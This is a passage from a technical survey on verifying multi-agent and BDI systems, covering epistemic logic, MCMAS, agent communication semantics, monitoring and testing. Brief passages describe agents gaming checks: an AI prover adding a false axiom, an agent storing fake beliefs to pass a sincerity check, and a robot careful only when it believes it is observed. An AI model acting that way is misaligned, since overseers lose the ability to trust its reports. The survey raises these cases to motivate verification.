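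Someone will still have to read what an AI system has proved. *AIProver* (2026), which deals with mathematics, explains that Lean can confirm that a proof is correct and has no gaps, but that a judge is needed to assess whether the formal version is faithful to the original text. An AI system asked to prove that the lifter frees the person could add the axiom that every lift succeeds. The kernel would accept the proof, and Jensen's consistency check might accept the axiom too, since a false statement about a robot need not contradict the other axioms. Someone who knows what the robot can lift would have to notice that the axiom is false.

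## The case for defining knowledge from outside the agent

A radio that resends a message until it receives an acknowledgement has no belief base, yet an engineer would say that it doesn't know whether the message has arrived. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, a paper from distributed computing, gives this way of speaking an exact meaning. It assigns each processor a view at every moment. A processor knows a fact if the fact is true at every point, in every possible run, where the processor has its current view.

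The definition works for any machine that has states, even if no one programmed it with mental states in mind. A thermostat whose strip has bent past a certain point knows the room is cold if the room is cold in every reachable state in which the strip is bent that far. Two observers who agree on the machine's possible states and on what it can distinguish must also agree on what it knows.

This also answers the grounding problem, because the possible worlds are states the system can reach, which a computer can work out. Sergot (2008), in *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic*, describes the approach as starting with a structure that represents the computer system and then interpreting the logic on it. The logic also allows nesting, so a specification can refer to what one agent knows about another's knowledge.

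### Interpreted systems

The standard model is the interpreted system, which Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi developed. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, build one from these parts:

- a finite set of local states for each agent
- a set of actions for each agent, and a protocol that lists the actions available in each local state
- a transition function for each agent, which determines its next local state from its present one and the actions that everyone takes
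- an environment with the same parts as an agent, which might represent an unreliable radio channel
- the initial global states, and a record of which basic facts are true in which global states

A global state combines one local state for each agent with one for the environment. The rule for knowledge is:

`K_i p` is true in global state g if and only if p is true in every reachable global state in which agent i has the same local state as in g.

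The result depends on what the verifier includes in the local state. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) gives the rule of thumb that the local state should contain the local information the agent may use to decide what to do. If the searcher's local state were only its current position, it would know nothing about the squares it had already visited, because its local state would be the same whether the current square was its first or its ninth. If the local state includes a record of the squares it has checked, and the model contains exactly one person and a perfect sensor, a searcher that has found eight squares empty knows that the person is in the ninth, even if its program never stores that conclusion.

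The definition is still in use. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) applies it to agents that may suffer failures while exchanging messages to agree on a decision.

### Sending one bit over a bad channel

The usual example is the bit-transmission protocol. A sender must tell a receiver the value of a bit over a channel that may lose messages but never alters them. The sender keeps sending the bit until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver does nothing until the bit arrives, and then sends acknowledgements forever.

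Sergot's version has six reachable global states. The table shows the three in which the bit is 0, and the other three mirror them. Each pair lists the sender's local state and then the receiver's, where ε means that nothing has arrived.

| Global state | Receiver knows the bit | Sender knows that the receiver knows | Receiver knows that the sender knows this |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(0, ε)` | No | No | No |
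| `(0, 0)` | Yes | No | No |
| `(0-ack, 0)` | Yes | Yes | No |

In `(0, ε)`, the receiver can't rule out `(1, ε)`, so it doesn't know the bit. Once the bit arrives, it does. But the sender is in the same local state in `(0, ε)` and `(0, 0)`, so it can't tell whether its message got through. When the acknowledgement arrives, the sender moves to the local state `0-ack`, which occurs only if the receiver has the bit. The sender now knows that the receiver knows it:

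`□ ((ack_received ∧ bit=0) → K_sender K_receiver bit=0)`

The receiver doesn't know that this has happened, because its local state is the same in `(0, 0)` and `(0-ack, 0)`. To inform it, the sender would have to acknowledge the acknowledgement. The receiver would then enter a new local state, but the sender wouldn't know whether that message had arrived. However many acknowledgements they exchange, whoever sends the last message doesn't know whether it arrived.

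The sender and receiver therefore never reach common knowledge of the bit, which would require that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Even in `(0-ack, 0)`, the receiver can't rule out `(0, 0)`. In `(0, 0)`, the sender can't rule out `(0, ε)`, and in `(0, ε)`, the receiver can't rule out `(1, ε)`. These three steps lead to a state where the bit is 1, so the two can't have common knowledge that it is 0.

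According to *On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication*, Chandy and Misra showed that in an asynchronous system, if Bob knows that Alice knows something only she could have discovered for herself, then a chain of messages must have led from her to him.

The rescue robots face the same problem if the searcher may leave only when it knows that the lifter knows the person's location. AJPF can't express this requirement, but here it can be written as `K_searcher K_lifter at(human,1,1)`.

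### How a checker computes knowledge

MCMAS is a model checker for interpreted systems. To find where `K_i p` is true, it does the following:

1. It finds every reachable state in which p is false.
2. It adds every reachable state that agent i can't tell apart from one of those.
3. The reachable states that remain are the ones in which agent i knows p.

To find where "the receiver knows that the bit is 0" holds, the checker first finds the three states in which the bit is 1 (step 1). Step 2 adds `(0, ε)`, which looks the same to the receiver as `(1, ε)`. The formula holds in the two remaining states, `(0, 0)` and `(0-ack, 0)`. For nested knowledge, the checker starts with the innermost part and repeats the procedure on the result. After a second round, for the sender, only `(0-ack, 0)` remains. After a third, for the receiver, no states remain.

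Large systems have too many states to list one by one, so MCMAS represents sets of states as formulas. Twenty yes-or-no variables can label a million states, and a formula over those variables can pick out any set of them. The checker stores each formula as an ordered binary decision diagram, which is a decision tree with its repeated parts merged. In a small example from Lomuscio and colleagues, merging reduces a tree from 15 nodes to 5. This makes step 2 fairly easy. The checker removes every variable that doesn't belong to agent i, which leaves all the states that match on agent i's variables, and then keeps only the reachable ones.

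One test of the MCMAS tool uses the muddy children puzzle. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see every forehead but its own. An adult announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if they are muddy. If two children are muddy, each sees one muddy forehead. When the other muddy child doesn't answer in the first round, each concludes that its own forehead must be muddy too. With k muddy children, the answer comes in round k. MCMAS handled 100 children in just over seven minutes with its default settings, although the mud can be distributed in about 10³⁰ ways.

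However, speed depends heavily on the problem. In another puzzle, prisoners visit a room one at a time and communicate only by switching a light on or off, until one of them can correctly announce that everyone has been there. With only 25 prisoners, the check took between 1 hour 41 minutes and 2 hours 25 minutes, depending on the order of the variables in the diagrams.

These figures aren't comparable with AJPF's, because MCMAS doesn't run the agent's program. Someone has to describe the system in MCMAS's input language, ISPL, or write a compiler that does so. Researchers have built compilers for security protocols and web services, and they used the security protocol compiler to confirm known bugs in some protocols and verify others. MCMAS computes a robot's knowledge from the states of the ISPL model, so a mistake in the model can make the results include knowledge that the robot doesn't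 have.

### What a group can bring about

MCMAS also handles alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, which can express what a group of agents is able to achieve. For example:

`⟨⟨searcher, lifter⟩⟩ ◇ free(human)`

The two robots have a strategy that eventually frees the person, whatever the environment and any other agents do. When a formula expressing this kind of property is true, the model checker MCMAS can often output the strategy. Lomuscio and colleagues use the story of Tian Ji, a general who races three horses against a king's three. The king's horse is faster in each class, but the general knows that the king will run his horses from fastest to slowest. MCMAS finds that the general can win two of the three races by racing his slowest horse against the king's fastest.

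Partial information makes ability harder to define. Suppose the person is behind either the left wall or the right wall, and the lifter can't tell which. In each state, some action reaches the person at the first attempt. If a strategy may choose a different action in each global state, the lifter counts as able to succeed at once, although in practice it would be guessing. A uniform strategy rules this out because it must choose the same action in all states that the agent can't tell apart. MCMAS supports both readings, and uses uniform strategies only if the user selects that option. A user who forgets to select it could approve a robot that must guess correctly to succeed.

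In *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, Léveillé (2025) uses MCMAS to write AgentSpeak plans automatically. He represents an agent's beliefs by the states it can't tell apart and its goals by ATL formulas, and turns the resulting strategies into plans. In his test, the generated plans allowed two agents to mine a treasure together. But he accepts a formula as true even when the action that works differs between states that look the same to the agent, so a true formula doesn't guarantee that the agent will select the plan that works.

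### Where checking becomes impossible

Lomuscio and colleagues note that if an agent knows only what its current local state reveals, adding knowledge operators to ATL or ordinary branching-time logic doesn't put model checking in a harder complexity class. Uniform strategies, which fix one action per local state, make model checking harder. An agent with ten local states and four actions in each has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 such strategies. Léveillé gives the complexity of checking ATL under incomplete information as PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method.

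If agents may also base their strategies on everything they have observed, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Researchers had long cited unpublished work by Yannakakis for this result. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) gives a formal proof by turning any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, into a game between agents. An algorithm for checking strategies could then determine whether any given machine runs forever, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

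The proof relies on agents having both partial information and perfect memory, and restricting either can help. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) recovers decidability for systems with hierarchical observation, in which the agents can be ranked so that each observes everything the next one observes. The rescue robots would qualify if the searcher could see all of the lifter's sensor readings. A verifier can also give an agent a limited memory by including recent observations in its local state. Storing ten yes-or-no readings multiplies the number of local states by up to 1,024.

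The undecidability result is about strategies. For knowledge, *Logic Column 19* (2007) reports that the checker MCK offers perfect recall as one of several options. *MCMAS-SLK* (2014) instead uses a richer language, strategy logic, whose formulas can refer to the strategies themselves.

An interpreted system also has a fixed list of agents. If a third robot joins the rescue, a result about two robots no longer applies. Checking a system for every possible number of agents is undecidable in general, so researchers look for classes of system where it can be done. Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* offers experimental versions of MCMAS. MCMAS-P handles an unlimited number of agents, and MCMAS-OP handles open systems, which agents may join or leave during a run.

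### An agent that is never mistaken

The most serious objection is that this kind of knowledge can't be false. The agent knows p if p is true in every state it can't tell apart from the present one. Those states always include the present one, so anything the agent knows is true.

A search robot with a dead sensor may wrongly conclude that a square is empty. If the model leaves out sensor failures, the robot knows that a square is empty whenever it detects nobody, so the checker cannot represent this mistake. If the model includes failures that the robot can't detect, the robot never learns from its sensor that a square is empty, because a person might be there unseen. A robot that had to know the area was empty before giving up would never give up. Neither model has a state in which the robot falsely "knows" that the area is empty, even though a rescue service would worry about exactly that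 error.

The best reply is to use knowledge as a standard for stored beliefs. A verifier can treat an entry in the belief base as an ordinary fact about the robot's local state, and then check:

`□ (B_searcher area_empty → K_searcher area_empty)`

Here B is the stored or derived belief and K is what the robot's information guarantees. In the model with sensor failures, the check fails and produces a run in which the sensor dies. Lomuscio and colleagues similarly check that a muddy child who claims to know really does know. The two approaches are therefore complementary, but anyone who wants to find errors still needs a belief store, or something like it, to compare with K.

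Lomuscio and Sergot's *Deontic Interpreted Systems* instead separates each agent's local states into those in which the agent is functioning correctly and those in which it isn't. The paper adds an operator for what one agent knows on the assumption that another is working properly. If the sensor is modelled as a separate agent, the searcher can know that a square is empty on the assumption that the sensor works, but this conclusion may be false if the sensor is faulty.

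Knowledge also depends on the whole system. Suppose someone changed the receiver's software so that it occasionally sent an acknowledgement before the bit had arrived. The sender would no longer know that the receiver had the bit, even though its own program and memory had not changed. A verifier who changes one agent may therefore have to recompute what all the others know.

This dependence causes trouble when a program's instructions refer to what an agent knows. For example, a program might tell the sender to keep sending until it knows that the receiver has the bit. *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2023) treats these programs as specifications that ordinary code may implement, provided that the tests for knowledge have a consistent answer across all possible runs. Sometimes no consistent answer exists. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*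 considers a channel that always delivers messages eventually, and a sender that should stop as soon as it knows that the receiver will get the bit. If the sender is going to send the bit, it already knows that the receiver will get it, so it shouldn't send. But if it doesn't send, the receiver will never get the bit, so it should. The paper solves this by letting the program test what would happen if the sender did nothing.

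### Information without reasoning

Knowledge in this sense is also closed under logical consequence, so logical omniscience remains. Sergot replies that `K_i p` is a "bird's eye" notion that outside observers attribute to the agent, and was never meant to describe the agent's reasoning. It means that the agent has enough information to determine p, whether or not it has worked p out.

Whether this reply is good enough depends on the requirement. For secrecy, assuming that agents have unlimited powers of deduction is an advantage, as in the dining cryptographers protocol. Several cryptographers want to find out whether one of them or their employer paid for dinner, without revealing which of them it was. Each tosses a coin and shows it only to the neighbour on the right, so everyone sees two coins. Each then announces whether the two coins match, but anyone who paid announces the opposite.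 If none of them paid, the number of "different" announcements is even, because the coins must change between heads and tails an even number of times around the table. A payer makes the number odd. The verifier wants to show that the others still don't know who paid. Proving this for cryptographers with unlimited powers of deduction also proves it for those with ordinary ones.

The same idealisation is a weakness when the requirement is that an agent should know something, because the search robot may have enough information to locate the person and still send no alert. The verifier has to check separately that the robot stores the belief or sends the message.

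### Goals and intentions have to come from somewhere

We can't infer what an agent wants from which states it can't tell apart. ATL doesn't help, because a group may be able to achieve many things that none of its members is trying to achieve. People who want goals and intentions in the specification have to add them to the model.

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) presents a logic for reasoning about trust between people and robots. Each agent has a set of goals and an intention, which can change during a run, and uncertain events are modelled with probabilities. An agent's beliefs depend on what it has observed and on "preference functions", which represent its assumptions about how likely other agents are to adopt particular goals and intentions. The logic expresses trust through belief. Competence trust is the belief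 that another agent is able to do a task, and disposition trust is the belief that it is willing.

In their example, Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If she invests her money with him, the total becomes $40, and he can either split it equally or keep it all. If Alice cares only about money, she should invest only if she thinks the chance that Bob will share is more than one half. Her estimate can be wrong because it comes from her own assumptions about him. This logic can therefore represent a driver who trusts an autopilot too much. But a verifier can't derive such assumptions from the system's states, so somebody has to supply them.

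Checking the full logic is undecidable. An agent's goals and intentions may depend on its entire history, which creates an infinite branching structure. Huang and colleagues identify restricted versions that are decidable, and some of these are tractable.

*A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (Cao, 2025) adds belief, preference and intention to branching-time logic. Belief is defined by an accessibility relation, as in the older BDI logics. For preference and intention, the model lists the sets of states that the agent prefers or intends at each state. To check whether an agent intends p, the algorithm finds the set of states where p is true and looks for it among the intended sets. Cao proves that the axioms are sound and complete, and that provability is decidable. However, whoever builds the model must supply both the belief relation and the lists, so the logic lacks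 the grounding that made interpreted systems attractive.

There is also a problem with the axioms, because together they imply that no agent can intend anything:

1. Suppose the lifter intends p. One axiom requires it to believe that p is false now but may become true.
2. Take any contradiction, such as "the rubble is clear and not clear". The lifter believes that the contradiction is false, and it believes that p is false, so it believes that the two are equivalent.
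3. Another axiom states that an agent that intends one thing, and believes it equivalent to a second, also intends the second. The lifter therefore intends the contradiction.
4. By the first axiom again, it must believe that the contradiction may become true. But the logic also makes it believe that this is impossible, and doesn't allow inconsistent beliefs.

A similar argument rules out desires, which Cao defines as preferences for something the agent believes to be false. The soundness and completeness proofs don't reveal the problem, since a logic can be sound and complete for models in which nobody ever intends anything. Cao's own example model contains no intentions. Limiting the axiom in step 3 to logically equivalent statements would block the argument.

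A BDI agent doesn't need such additions, because its stored goals are part of its local state. A verifier can mark the states that contain a certain goal and require, for instance, that a lifter with the goal of freeing the person will go to them if it knows where they are. If a machine stores no goals, someone has to choose them for it, and two observers who agree about everything the machine knows may still disagree about its goals.

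## The case for specifying only what can be observed

Model checking, deductive proof and interpreted systems all require information about an agent's internals, such as its program or a model of its states. In an electronic market, the agents belong to different companies, and a buyer can't inspect the beliefs of a seller's agent or the code that produces them. Some researchers conclude that a standard for such agents should refer only to messages and other public events, because nobody can enforce a rule about something that only the accused party can see. They can hold this view and still accept that agents have beliefs.

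The dispute arose over agent communication languages, which define the types of message that agents from different developers can exchange. An early one, KQML, split into dialects, so agents from different projects couldn't interpret each other's messages. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body of companies and universities, tried to prevent this by defining each type of message exactly in terms of beliefs and intentions.

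### What an "inform" message requires

In its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, FIPA (2002) sets three conditions for sending an "inform" message. The sender believes the statement, intends the receiver to believe it too, and doesn't already believe that the receiver has any knowledge of whether it is true. For a sender i, a receiver j and a statement φ, the formal definition has a precondition and an intended effect:

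- Precondition: `B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)`
- Intended effect: `B_j φ`

`Bif_j φ` means that j either believes φ or believes its negation, and `Uif_j φ` means that j is uncertain about it. Whether the receiver comes to believe φ depends on how much it trusts the sender. Agents don't have to use "inform", but those that do must follow its definition.

The second half of the precondition rules out some ordinary messages. Suppose a buyer and a seller have agreed on a price, and the seller wants to close the negotiation with "so the price is $5". The seller believes the buyer already knows this, so it is not allowed to send the message as an "inform".

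Other messages in the library report the sender's mental state. An agent that "agrees" to a request informs the other agent that it intends to carry it out, and an agent that "cancels" a request says that it no longer has the intention behind it. In one of FIPA's examples, an agent proposes to sell 50 boxes of plums for $5. By definition, it is informing the buyer that it will intend to make the sale once the buyer wants this and the conditions are met. If the plums never arrive, the seller may have lied, which violates the definition of the proposal, or it may have changed its mind later, which does not.

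An outside party can't tell whether an agent believes what it says. Suppose a seller's agent tells a buyer that it has 1,000 oranges in stock. If an auditor counts only 900, the agent may have sincerely relied on an old figure. Even if the auditor counts 1,000, the agent may have made the number up and happened to be right. Collecting more messages doesn't help, because any sequence of messages from a sincere agent could also come from a program that stores none of it as a belief.

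### When an outsider could check

Wooldridge's *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999) treats the definition of a message as a specification for the sender's program. Testing whether an agent follows the language then becomes an ordinary verification problem. The verifier has to show that the program meets the definition's condition whenever it sends the message. To do this, the verifier needs access to the program and a definite way to interpret the condition in terms of the program's states. FIPA's definitions fail the second requirement because they refer to beliefs and intentions, which nobody knows how to attribute to arbitrary programs. Wooldridge had already made this argument in 1998.

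He solves this by defining "inform" in terms of knowledge, as in an interpreted system, instead of belief. An agent may inform another of φ only if it knows φ. An agent's local state consists of its current place in the program and the values of its variables. His language also has a "commit" message, which an agent may send only if it knows it will perform a certain action before a certain condition becomes true.

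This gives the verifier something exact to prove, but it changes the requirement. Knowledge can't be false, so a seller with a faulty stock counter violates the definition when it reports the wrong number, even if it is honest. The proof also requires every agent's program, because what one agent knows depends on what the others can do. A company that owns all the agents could provide their programs, but the operator of a market open to strangers could not.

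*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* takes a narrower approach, defining what messages mean only for agents written in the programming language AgentSpeak. A verifier with the code can look up such an agent's beliefs, but the definitions don't cover a trading partner written in another language.

### Singh's objection

Munindar Singh argued in 1998 that access to an agent's code wouldn't solve the problem in general. Most agents have no data structure for beliefs, and two agents with identical belief structures may still act differently because the rest of their programs differ. If the standard let each designer decide what counted as a belief, compliance would depend on the documentation, and Singh pointed out that a designer could then comply by adding a comment saying the program was correct.

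He also objected to building sincerity into the language, because companies that negotiate with each other can't assume it. His alternative was a social semantics, which *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) describes as defining a message by the observable changes it makes to the relationships between agents. For example, a bidder at an auction owes the price even if she never meant to pay.

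Such a standard can still require sincerity if it defines sincerity in public terms. Singh, for example, suggested requiring sellers to quote the same price to every buyer within a given period. Anyone who can collect the quotes can check whether a seller complied.

His argument about code is less convincing for BDI programs, where the interpreter chooses plans by testing stored beliefs. But a standard that worked only for BDI programs would force every company in the market to build its agents that way.

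### Checking sincerity when the code is open

Wooldridge and colleagues present MABLE, a language designed for checking agents whose code is available. Its programs resemble C programs, but each agent also has desires, intentions and beliefs, including beliefs about other agents' mental states. Developers define the messages in a separate file, so they can test the same agents under different definitions. The compiler translates the whole system into Promela so that Spin can check it. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) had already applied model checking to message definitions using a variant of MABLE.

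In one example, an agent starts with three beliefs, that a = 10, b = 2 and c = 5, and chooses one of them to send to a second agent. The verifier wants to show that it is sincere about a:

`□ (agent1 sends inform(a = 10) → B_agent1 a = 10)`

The checker confirms this. Wooldridge and colleagues then delete the line that gives the agent its belief about a, and define "inform" so that an agent may always send it. The claim now fails, because in some runs the agent reports a value it doesn't believe. If the definition had required the sender to believe the content, the agent would have waited until it did, possibly forever.

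The file also determines how a message affects its receiver. A credulous agent believes whatever others tell it, while a sceptical one believes only that the sender wants it to believe the message. The checker confirms that a credulous receiver eventually believes that a = 10. Whether a sceptical receiver does depends on the rest of its program.

The sincerity check covers only the first half of FIPA's precondition, since it doesn't test what the sender believes about the receiver. MABLE also requires a closed system with finitely many states, so the developer has to model any outside party as another agent.

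A dishonest company could also cheat easily, because MABLE agents can add beliefs to their own mental states. It could make its agent store each statement as a belief just before sending it. The agent would then pass the check even if the belief had no other effect on its behaviour. Open code therefore helps only if someone also examines how the agent acquires and uses its beliefs.

### Commitments between a debtor and a creditor

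A social commitment is a publicly recorded obligation from one agent, the debtor, to another, the creditor. The usual notation has four parts:

`C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)`

Under a commitment, the debtor owes the creditor a result if a condition becomes true. Messages create and change commitments, so anyone who can see the messages and knows the rules can work out who owes what, without any information about what the agents believe.

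Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti (2004) define a library of messages by their effects on commitments, whose syntax is compatible with FIPA's. Their model also includes norms and authorisations, which specify who may perform which actions. For example, only an authorised agent can commit a farm to selling its plums.

FIPA's plum sale can serve as an example, with some deadlines added. Suppose the market's rules say that a proposal creates this commitment:

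`C(seller, buyer, $5 paid by Tuesday noon, 50 boxes delivered by Thursday noon)`

A successful sale goes like this:

| Event | Seller's commitment |
|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00: the seller sends its proposal | Created, with nothing owed yet |
| Tuesday, 9:00: the buyer pays $5 | The seller now owes the delivery |
| Wednesday, 16:00: the carrier records the delivery of 50 boxes | Discharged |

If the buyer doesn't pay by Tuesday noon, the commitment expires. If the seller withdraws the offer on Monday afternoon, it cancels the commitment before owing anything. Withdrawing after the buyer has paid is more serious, and the market needs a rule for it, perhaps that the seller must refund the money and pay a penalty. Singh's proposal lets agents cancel commitments, but further commitments limit when they may do so.

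If Thursday noon passes without a delivery or a permitted cancellation, the seller has violated the commitment, whether it lied on Monday or changed its mind on Wednesday. Under FIPA's definition, nobody could determine which of these had happened.

The same approach works for "inform". A seller that says its plums are fresh commits itself to that claim being true. An honest mistake then counts as a violation, but it leaves the buyer with bad plums just as a lie would.

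The parties must also be able to observe the result. The arrival of the plums isn't a message, so someone has to report it. If only the buyer could report it, a dishonest buyer could put the seller in breach by staying silent. The example therefore relies on a carrier's record, although both sides then have to trust the carrier.

### Monitoring the messages

A protocol specifies which messages may follow which. Mascardi and colleagues describe one for selling oranges. The buyer proposes an amount and a price, and the seller accepts, refuses or makes a counter-proposal. After a counter-proposal, the buyer has the same three options. A runtime monitor for this protocol only has to store the last message and its sender. If a buyer accepts its own proposal, the monitor reports a violation immediately. The monitor doesn't need access to either agent's program, so it works just as well if one of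 them is built on a language model.

The seller in this example also follows private rules. It accepts a price of at least 2 euros if it has enough oranges. It refuses if it doesn't have enough or if the price is 1 euro or less. Otherwise, it proposes the price halfway between the buyer's offer and 2 euros, so it counters an offer of 1.20 euros with 1.60. If the seller refuses an offer of 2 euros for 100 oranges, it has broken its rules unless it has fewer than 100 in stock. A monitor that sees only messages can't determine whether the seller broke its rules, but it can confirm that the protocol allows a refusal at that point.

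*Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) describes trace expressions, a notation for writing such protocols. Each expression defines a set of permitted sequences of events, and the monitor checks whether the expression allows each new event at that point in the sequence. In most experiments, total checking time grew only in proportion to the number of events.

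A monitor sees only the part of a run that has happened so far. It can declare a requirement violated if no continuation could satisfy it, or satisfied if every continuation would. In all other cases, it has to leave the requirement undecided. For a market that never closes, this gives the following results:

| Requirement | Can a finite run show a violation? | Can a finite run show that it is satisfied? |
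|---|---|---|
| The seller never ships an unpaid order | Yes | No |
| The buyer eventually makes a payment | No | Yes |
| Every proposal eventually gets an answer | No | No |
| Every proposal gets an answer within 24 hours | Yes | No |

A monitor can never tell whether the third requirement has been met or violated, because a late answer may still come, and a seller that has answered every proposal so far may ignore the next. With the 24-hour limit, the monitor needs a clock, because a missing answer isn't an event that could trigger a check.

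The buyer and seller can also disagree about the order of events. Suppose the seller withdraws its offer just as the buyer pays, and the two messages cross. Each company's record shows its own message first, so the seller concludes that it owes nothing and the buyer concludes that the seller owes 50 boxes of plums. The market could use the log on its own server to settle the order, as long as both companies trust whoever runs the server.

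### Breaches, reasons and good behaviour

In the plum sale, a monitor reports the missing delivery at noon on Thursday, when the plums are already late. A monitor that checks each message before passing it on can prevent some violations, but it can't make an agent do something the agent has failed to do. A market can reduce the damage by holding the buyer's payment until the plums arrive, because money can compensate for late fruit. But if a rescue robot leaves the disaster area too early, even a prompt report may come too late to help a person trapped under the rubble.

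Costantini proposes that agents check themselves while they run. The designer specifies a sequence of events that triggers a check, a property that should hold over some period, and optionally a countermeasure, such as replacing a faulty component. The designer can also list later events that would make the check irrelevant. Because the agent performs the check itself, it can inspect its own internal state and may be able to correct a problem before it affects anyone else. Costantini argues that checks before deployment aren't enough for agents that learn or for systems that new agents can join.

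Self-checks are useful to the seller's owner, but they don't give the buyer much more assurance, because a buyer who can't inspect the seller's beliefs can't inspect its self-checks either. Costantini also suggests that an agent could override its built-in behaviour with rules it has learned, and someone would then have to verify those rules too.

A record of commitments also doesn't show why an agent failed. The seller may have lost the order through a software fault, or it may have sold the plums to someone who offered more. The buyer is owed the same compensation either way. The seller's owner needs to know the cause in order to repair the agent, but the owner has the code and can examine the agent's beliefs and intentions. Singh thought designers could still use beliefs and intentions to build agents that behaved properly in public, as long as the standard didn't refer to those beliefs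 and intentions.

A harder case is an agent that behaves well for bad reasons. A seller might deliver a hundred small orders on time only to win a large one, then keep the money without delivering. Until then, its record is perfect. For an order of plums, it is probably good enough to reply that the seller hasn't yet wronged anyone, and that a careful buyer could pay for the large order in instalments.

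A robot lifting rubble around a trapped person should work carefully even when it believes its operator isn't watching. If it were careful only when it believed it was being watched, an operator who reviewed only the monitored runs would find nothing wrong. But the rescue service can demand the robot's code before buying it, so the service doesn't need to limit its specification to what an outsider can observe. If the robot is a BDI program, a model checker can search for a run in which the robot believes nobody is watching and lifts the rubble carelessly.

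## Can testing and simulation be enough?

Model checking the lifter's program doesn't cover its motors or its radio, and a proof in Isabelle may apply to a simplified copy of the program. A test runs the whole system. If the lifter fails to free a dummy from under a slab on a training ground, the team has found a fault, whether it lies in a plan, a sensor or a software library that nobody thought to model. Testers don't need to learn a formal logic, and they can start before the program is finished.

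A passed test shows only that one run was correct. Relying on tests is therefore justified only if a manageable number of runs can represent all the others.

### Requirements that domain experts can read

Several groups have adapted ordinary software testing to cognitive agents. Koeman and colleagues (2018) worked on detecting failures automatically in GOAL programs. *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a BDI simulation of how residents respond to a bushfire. The simulation is part of an evacuation planning tool that emergency services were trialling.

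Each requirement is a short story about what someone wants from the system, followed by conditions of the form "given a certain situation, when something happens, then the agent should respond in a certain way". One requirement is about residents who look after other people. Given that a resident believes it has dependants, when it adopts the goal of making an initial response, then it should eventually believe it is on its way to them.

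The tests can refer to beliefs and goals because the simulator logs them. The testing software uses the log to reconstruct each agent's mental state at every time step and look for moments when a requirement applies. It reports violated requirements separately from those the run never tested, for instance because the triggering event didn't happen, so testers can see where they need more runs.

The team checked logs of 40 agents against nine sets of requirements, using simulations that experts had already accepted. The requirements applied 7,462 times, and the agents met them in all but six cases. In those six, the simulation ended before the resident adopted the goal of evacuating. These were not real violations, because the requirement was only that residents eventually adopt the goal, and a longer simulation confirmed that all the agents did.

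The researchers then edited some logs by hand to introduce 35 errors, and their software found every one. This is good evidence that the software checks logs correctly. It doesn't show how often testing would find a fault in a program, because a tester first has to produce a run in which the fault appears.

Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff (2023) came closer to measuring this in *A Behaviour-Driven Approach for Testing Requirements via User and System Stories*. They wrote tests for individual goals, plans and beliefs of a search-and-rescue drone, then assessed the tests with mutation testing, in which software makes many small changes to the program, one at a time, and checks whether at least one test fails. The tests ran 87% of the lines of code and detected 92% of all the changes, and 95% of the changes to code they ran.

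One of the changes the tests missed would be serious in a real rescue. The drone's goal of exploring an area should succeed once the drone believes it has explored more than 95% of the area. The mutation software replaced this condition with "true", so the drone would abandon the search the first time it checked whether it had finished. Every test still passed, because the requirement described when the goal should succeed but not when it shouldn't. The researchers wrote the missing requirement, and the new test detected the change.

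A test can also share a mistake with the code. The requirement is that the explored share be more than 95%, but the published code accepts exactly 95%. The published test sets the share to exactly 95% and checks that the goal succeeds, so it passes. The difference is harmless here, but it shows that people can misread a requirement when they turn it into a test, just as they can when they turn it into a formula.

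### Running the real program in a simulator

A rescue service can't endanger people to test its robots, so much of the testing has to take place in simulation. Developers often write a second version of their agents for the simulator, so the results may not apply to the version they deploy. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, avoid this by running the same agent code in both settings. The agents get the time, random numbers, percepts and messages through an interface, and either the simulator or the real platform can supply them. Because the simulator controls every chance event, a developer can repeat a failed run exactly.

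The simulator's builder must also decide how finely to divide the agents' work. In the coarsest version, every agent completes a full cycle of sensing, deliberating and acting in each simulation step. In a finer version, each agent still completes its cycle without interruption, but different agents can do so at different times. In the finest version that the researchers tested, the three phases are separate events, so the world can change after an agent senses it but before the agent acts.

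Baiardi and colleagues compared these versions on 17 simulated drones. A leader flew in a circle, and 16 followers had to stay evenly spaced around it. The researchers deliberately wrote a simple program that relied on the drones staying in step. They ran each experiment 100 times, varying the starting positions and, in the two finer versions, the timings.

When each drone ran one cycle per second, the followers kept their formation in the coarsest simulation but lost it when the simulation separated the phases. Running two cycles per second solved the problem as long as the drones had similar timing. When their timing varied a lot, the two finer simulations gave different results even at that speed.

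A developer who used only the coarse simulation would have approved a program that doesn't work. When the researchers ran the same code as concurrent threads on a desktop computer, the formation again failed to settle, much as it had in the finest simulation. They didn't fly real drones. They also chose a program that depended on timing, so the experiment shows that a coarse simulation can hide a fault, but not how often this happens. Model checkers can have the same weakness. For example, AJPF checks properties only at the end of an agent's full cycle.

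### Counting the paths

Even with a perfect simulator, testers must still decide how many runs to try. Winikoff and Cranefield investigated this question by counting the paths through a BDI program. A path is a sequence of actions, each marked as a success or a failure.

A goal-plan tree represents the program. Each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it, and each plan branches into its subgoals. The agent achieves a goal if any one of the plans for it succeeds, but a plan succeeds only if every step in it does.

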